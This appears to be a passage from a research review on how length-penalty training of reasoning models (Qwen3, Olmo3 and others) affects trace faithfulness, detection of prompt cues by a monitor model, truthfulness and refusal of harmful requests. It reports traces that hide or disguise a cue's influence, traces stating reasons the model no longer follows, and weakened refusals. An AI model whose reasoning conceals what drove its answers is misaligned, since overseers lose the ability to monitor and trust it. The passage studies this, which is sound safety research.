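Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on about 2,200 competition problems. They trained each model separately with ThinkPrune's cutoff, L1-Exact's token target and the Kimi k1.5 penalty. They tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings for each of the three original models and 15 in all.

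The researchers wanted to know whether the traces were still faithful, meaning that they reflected what decided the answer. Nobody can observe that directly, so they used a measure from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). If a trace gives the real reason for an answer, reading it should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar question.

Most of the questions describe a real person and ask for a prediction, such as whether a patient has diabetes. Three other models see one question and the tested model's answer, then predict its answer about a similar person, first without the trace and then with it. If their accuracy is $a_0$ without the trace and $a_1$ with it, the gain is

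$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

Before any length penalty, Olmo3-7B's traces raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points, or a gain of 38%. Explanations score on this measure only if a reader can use them. As *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out, a model's raw weights determine its answers perfectly, but a person could learn almost nothing from reading them.

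Much larger models don't do much better. Mayne and colleagues measured gains of 11% to 37% across 18 models, mostly from the explanations the models gave to users. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

In the next table, the first number in each cell is the gain. The second is consistency, the share of ten answers to the same question that match the model's most common one:

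| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7%, 89.1% | 29.8%, 90.9% | 38.4%, 91.9% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0%, 87.9% | 29.6%, 91.3% | 38.5%, 91.5% |
| Kimi k1.5 penalty | 23.0%, 84.9% | 33.1%, 90.9% | 29.7%, 88.8% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6%, 88.0% | 30.6%, 89.4% | 21.5%, 84.7% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3%, 87.1% | 26.4%, 89.3% | 21.3%, 84.4% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4%, 86.2% | 25.3%, 87.8% | 20.3%, 83.2% |

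The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Eight of the 11 come from L1, and each L1 model appears three times, so the count overstates how widespread the losses are. ThinkPrune lowered the gain in one model out of three, and the Kimi penalty lowered it in two.

The Kimi penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, to about 350 tokens, and they explained slightly more than before. The margins of error on the two gains overlap, so the improvement may not be real, but there is no sign that the traces lost anything the predictors could use.

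### Answers that stopped following the stated reason

If a model says yes to a question 60% of the time, nobody can correctly predict its answer more than 60% of the time, however good its explanation. Lower consistency therefore reduces the maximum possible gain. Across the 15 settings, the change in the gain correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and only 0.46 with the change in trace length.

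Some of the higher correlation arises because consistency, by definition, sets a ceiling on the gain. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also estimated that the lower ceiling accounted for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where the gain fell. For Qwen3-4B under L1's two shorter targets, it accounted for only about a quarter, so the traces themselves had probably become less informative there.

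The diabetes questions give the clearest example of inconsistency. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose in its traces as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes 91% of the time for diabetic glucose, about half the time for prediabetic glucose and a quarter of the time for normal glucose. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, so a reader could not have told from them that the model no longer reliably acted on it.

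Training made answers more consistent on some other tasks. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of a bank's marketing calls, L1 training raised its consistency from 74.7% to 83–85%, and the gain rose by about 20 points.

The traces were least helpful when the model's answer differed between the two similar people. Even before training, reading the trace made the predictors two or three points less accurate on those pairs. In one pair, the patients differed only in genetic risk, and Olmo3-7B answered no for the low-risk patient and yes for the medium-risk one. Its trace for the first patient set aside genetic risk and focused on glucose, so all three predictors predicted no for the second patient too. Without the trace, all three had predicted correctly. After training, accuracy on such pairs fell by a further three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings.

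### Admitting an outside influence

A trace can also have a narrower use, which is to show that something in the prompt swayed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call this monitorability. They added a cue favouring one answer to the prompt, then had a monitor model judge from each trace whether the cue had influenced the result.

The score allows for answers that would have matched the cue anyway. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 10% of the time without the cue and 40% of the time with it. The cue then accounts for at least three-quarters of the matching answers given when it is present. If the monitor flags 60% of those answers, the adjusted detection rate is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. The score multiplies this by the rate at which the monitor correctly clears traces with nothing to find, so if that rate is 90%, the score is 0.72.

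One kind of cue was the user's opinion, either stated in a profile or implied by emails and messages. No penalised model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still began with a summary of the user's views and then related the answer to them.

The other kind was a sentence in a medical question saying that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong option. Most penalised models lost 0.1 or less, but L1 with a 512-token target lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three base models, including a fall from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The drop depended on how far the traces had shrunk from the model's own starting length rather than on their absolute length. Olmo3-7B at this setting scored 0.49, although its traces were longer than those of Qwen3-8B under ThinkPrune, which scored 0.83.

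Heavy shortening obscured the cue's role in the traces in two ways. Qwen3-8B often left the cue out. The monitor judged that the trace had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that followed it, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but treated it as agreeing with a clinical argument (37%, up from 11%). In any single trace of that kind, the clinical argument might really have come first.

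The score also doesn't measure how strongly a cue affects the model. Telling Olmo3-7B which diagnosis was most common raised its chance of choosing that option by 25 points before training with the Kimi penalty and by 39 points after. The effect of users' opinions hardly changed.

### More open about hints

The 2026 experiments that included the spelling test seem to contradict the medical results. The researchers applied Arora and Zanette's penalty to Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and also tested the 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had released. They asked 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. For responses that switched to the hinted option, they used a judge model to check whether the trace cited the hint as a reason. The more a penalty had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often its traces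 cited the hint as a reason.

They also asked Qwen3-4B directly whether the hint had been a significant input. The penalised version answered yes more often, even when given the original model's trace instead of its own.

Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, that their penalty made models less faithful, after searching the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later researchers largely reproduced that result with the same kind of search, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from how faithfulness is defined. A word search counts a trace as faithful even if the model writes that the professor favours A but that it should work out the answer itself, which is a denial that it relied on the hint. Suppose that out of 100 switched answers, 60 traces mention the hint and 20 openly rely on it before training, and 45 mention it and 30 openly rely on it afterwards. Faithfulness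 has fallen by a quarter if a mention is enough, but risen by half if the trace must openly rely on the hint.

Neither definition tests what the prediction measure tests, because a trace can reveal that the model followed a hint without helping anyone predict the model's answers to questions that have no hint. Mayne and colleagues also object that tests of this kind depend on tricking the model, so they become less informative as models become harder to trick.

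Different definitions don't explain the conflict with the medical-cue results, because the monitor in that test also required the trace to treat the cue as a reason. The type of penalty may matter, since the severe losses came only from L1 at its shortest target. The hint test also covers only answers that switched, and training may change which answers switch. Neither team ran the other's test on its own models.

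There is no good explanation so far for why the penalised models acknowledged the hint more often. Shorter traces explain the increase only partly, since the penalised models still acknowledged the hint more often at the same length. The researchers estimate that the change in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained under the strongest penalty. Among traces of equal length, models were more likely to acknowledge the hint in those with more backtracking, but the penalty made backtracking rarer overall, so backtracking doesn't explain the increase either. The researchers speculate that a model may go back and forth between its own answer and the hinted one until it cites the hint to decide between them.

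### Unanswerable questions and harmful requests

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured truthfulness by giving models passages that didn't contain the answer to the question asked and counting how often the models acknowledged this. They also sent the models 400 harmful requests and measured refusal accuracy, the share of responses that another model classified as safe.

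The table gives values before and after each kind of training. Besides L1, it includes Thinkless, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to think at length, and DPO, which here trains a model to prefer answers that are both shorter and better:

| Model and training | Tokens, unanswerable | Truthfulness | Tokens, harmful | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, L1-Exact | 1,125 → 395 | 51.0% → 34.6% | 655 → 643 | 21.5% → 20.3% |
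| R1-Distill 1.5B, Thinkless | 487 → 691 | 53.2% → 36.4% | 552 → 769 | 18.3% → 15.3% |
| R1-Distill 7B, L1-Exact | 373 → 362 | 60.2% → 56.4% | 738 → 633 | 30.5% → 29.0% |
| R1-Distill 7B, DPO | 373 → 231 | 60.2% → 63.4% | 738 → 567 | 30.5% → 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, L1-Exact | 523 → 373 | 75.8% → 79.0% | 682 → 553 | 68.8% → 58.8% |

L1-Exact lowered truthfulness by 16 points in the smallest model but raised it by three in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B also became ten points less likely to respond safely to a harmful request. With 400 requests, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and L1-Max produced a similar one.

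Small gains in truthfulness call for more caution, because some of the tests may have cut responses off early, which would favour any model that finishes sooner. The original Qwen3-8B scored only 63.0% on MATH500 in these tests, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured 92%, and it scored 60.0% on the much harder AIME 2025.

Response length alone can't explain the pattern. Thinkless reduced truthfulness in one small model as much as L1 did in the other, but it made responses longer. The 7-billion-parameter model lost almost four points under L1 with responses of nearly the same length, and gained three under DPO with responses 38% shorter.

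Longer reasoning doesn't reliably stop models from answering unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models abstain less often than the ordinary models they were built from, and that giving the model s1.1 a larger reasoning budget made it more accurate but worse at abstaining. The models often expressed uncertainty in the reasoning trace and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that models show signs of recognising an unanswerable question while reasoning, yet often fail to abstain.

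Training on correctness alone never rewards a model for abstaining, which could make the model less truthful regardless of how long it reasons. This may be part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B improved.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that refusal accuracy on harmful requests may fall because retraining overwrites some of the model's earlier safety training, or because a shorter trace leaves less room to consider the harm. Qwen3-8B's refusal accuracy also fell, to 63.0%, when they added "Be concise" to its instructions. That drop involved no retraining, and the model's responses to those requests grew from 682 tokens to 880.

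### Shorter traces or a changed model?

The L1 models can help separate the two explanations, because each can write traces of different lengths with the same weights. With a 3,000-token target, the L1 version of Qwen3-8B wrote nearly as much on general-knowledge questions as the original model (1,438 tokens against 1,595). Yet its answers in the prediction tests were less consistent at this target than at 512 tokens. The L1 version of Qwen3-4B was also less consistent at the higher target. Retraining therefore explains the inconsistency better than short traces do, although a high target may also have made the models pad their reasoning.

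Olmo3-7B hardly followed its length targets. Its average trace on MATH500 stayed between 1,231 and 1,422 tokens whatever the target, and its accuracy fell from 92% to about 70%. L1 training had evidently damaged its reasoning in general, so its erratic diabetes answers are weak evidence about the effect of brevity. But good mathematics scores don't guarantee consistency elsewhere. Under the Kimi penalty, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 89% to 90%, while its consistency in the prediction tests fell by four points. Nohara and colleagues linked longer responses in mathematics to more variation among a model's answers, which is another reason not to attribute the inconsistency to short traces alone.

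The results with medical cues suggest that shorter output reduces monitorability. For Qwen3-4B, the same L1 weights lost little monitorability at the 3,000-token target, more at 1,000 and most at 512. Writing less can apparently make a model less likely to disclose a cue, while a loss of predictability can come from the training itself.

The hint experiments include a control that the other two studies lack, a model trained on the same mathematics with the penalty set to zero. The penalised models refused requests involving fraud and deception more tersely than the control but complied with nearly the same share of them, which makes it less likely that length penalties in general weaken safety training. In a judge model's ratings of answers to 100 real user prompts, the penalised Qwen3-4B made about as many confident false claims and self-contradictions as the control, though a sample that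 small could easily miss a modest difference. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared their models only with the originals, so some of the lost consistency could come from further training on competition problems rather than from the length penalty.
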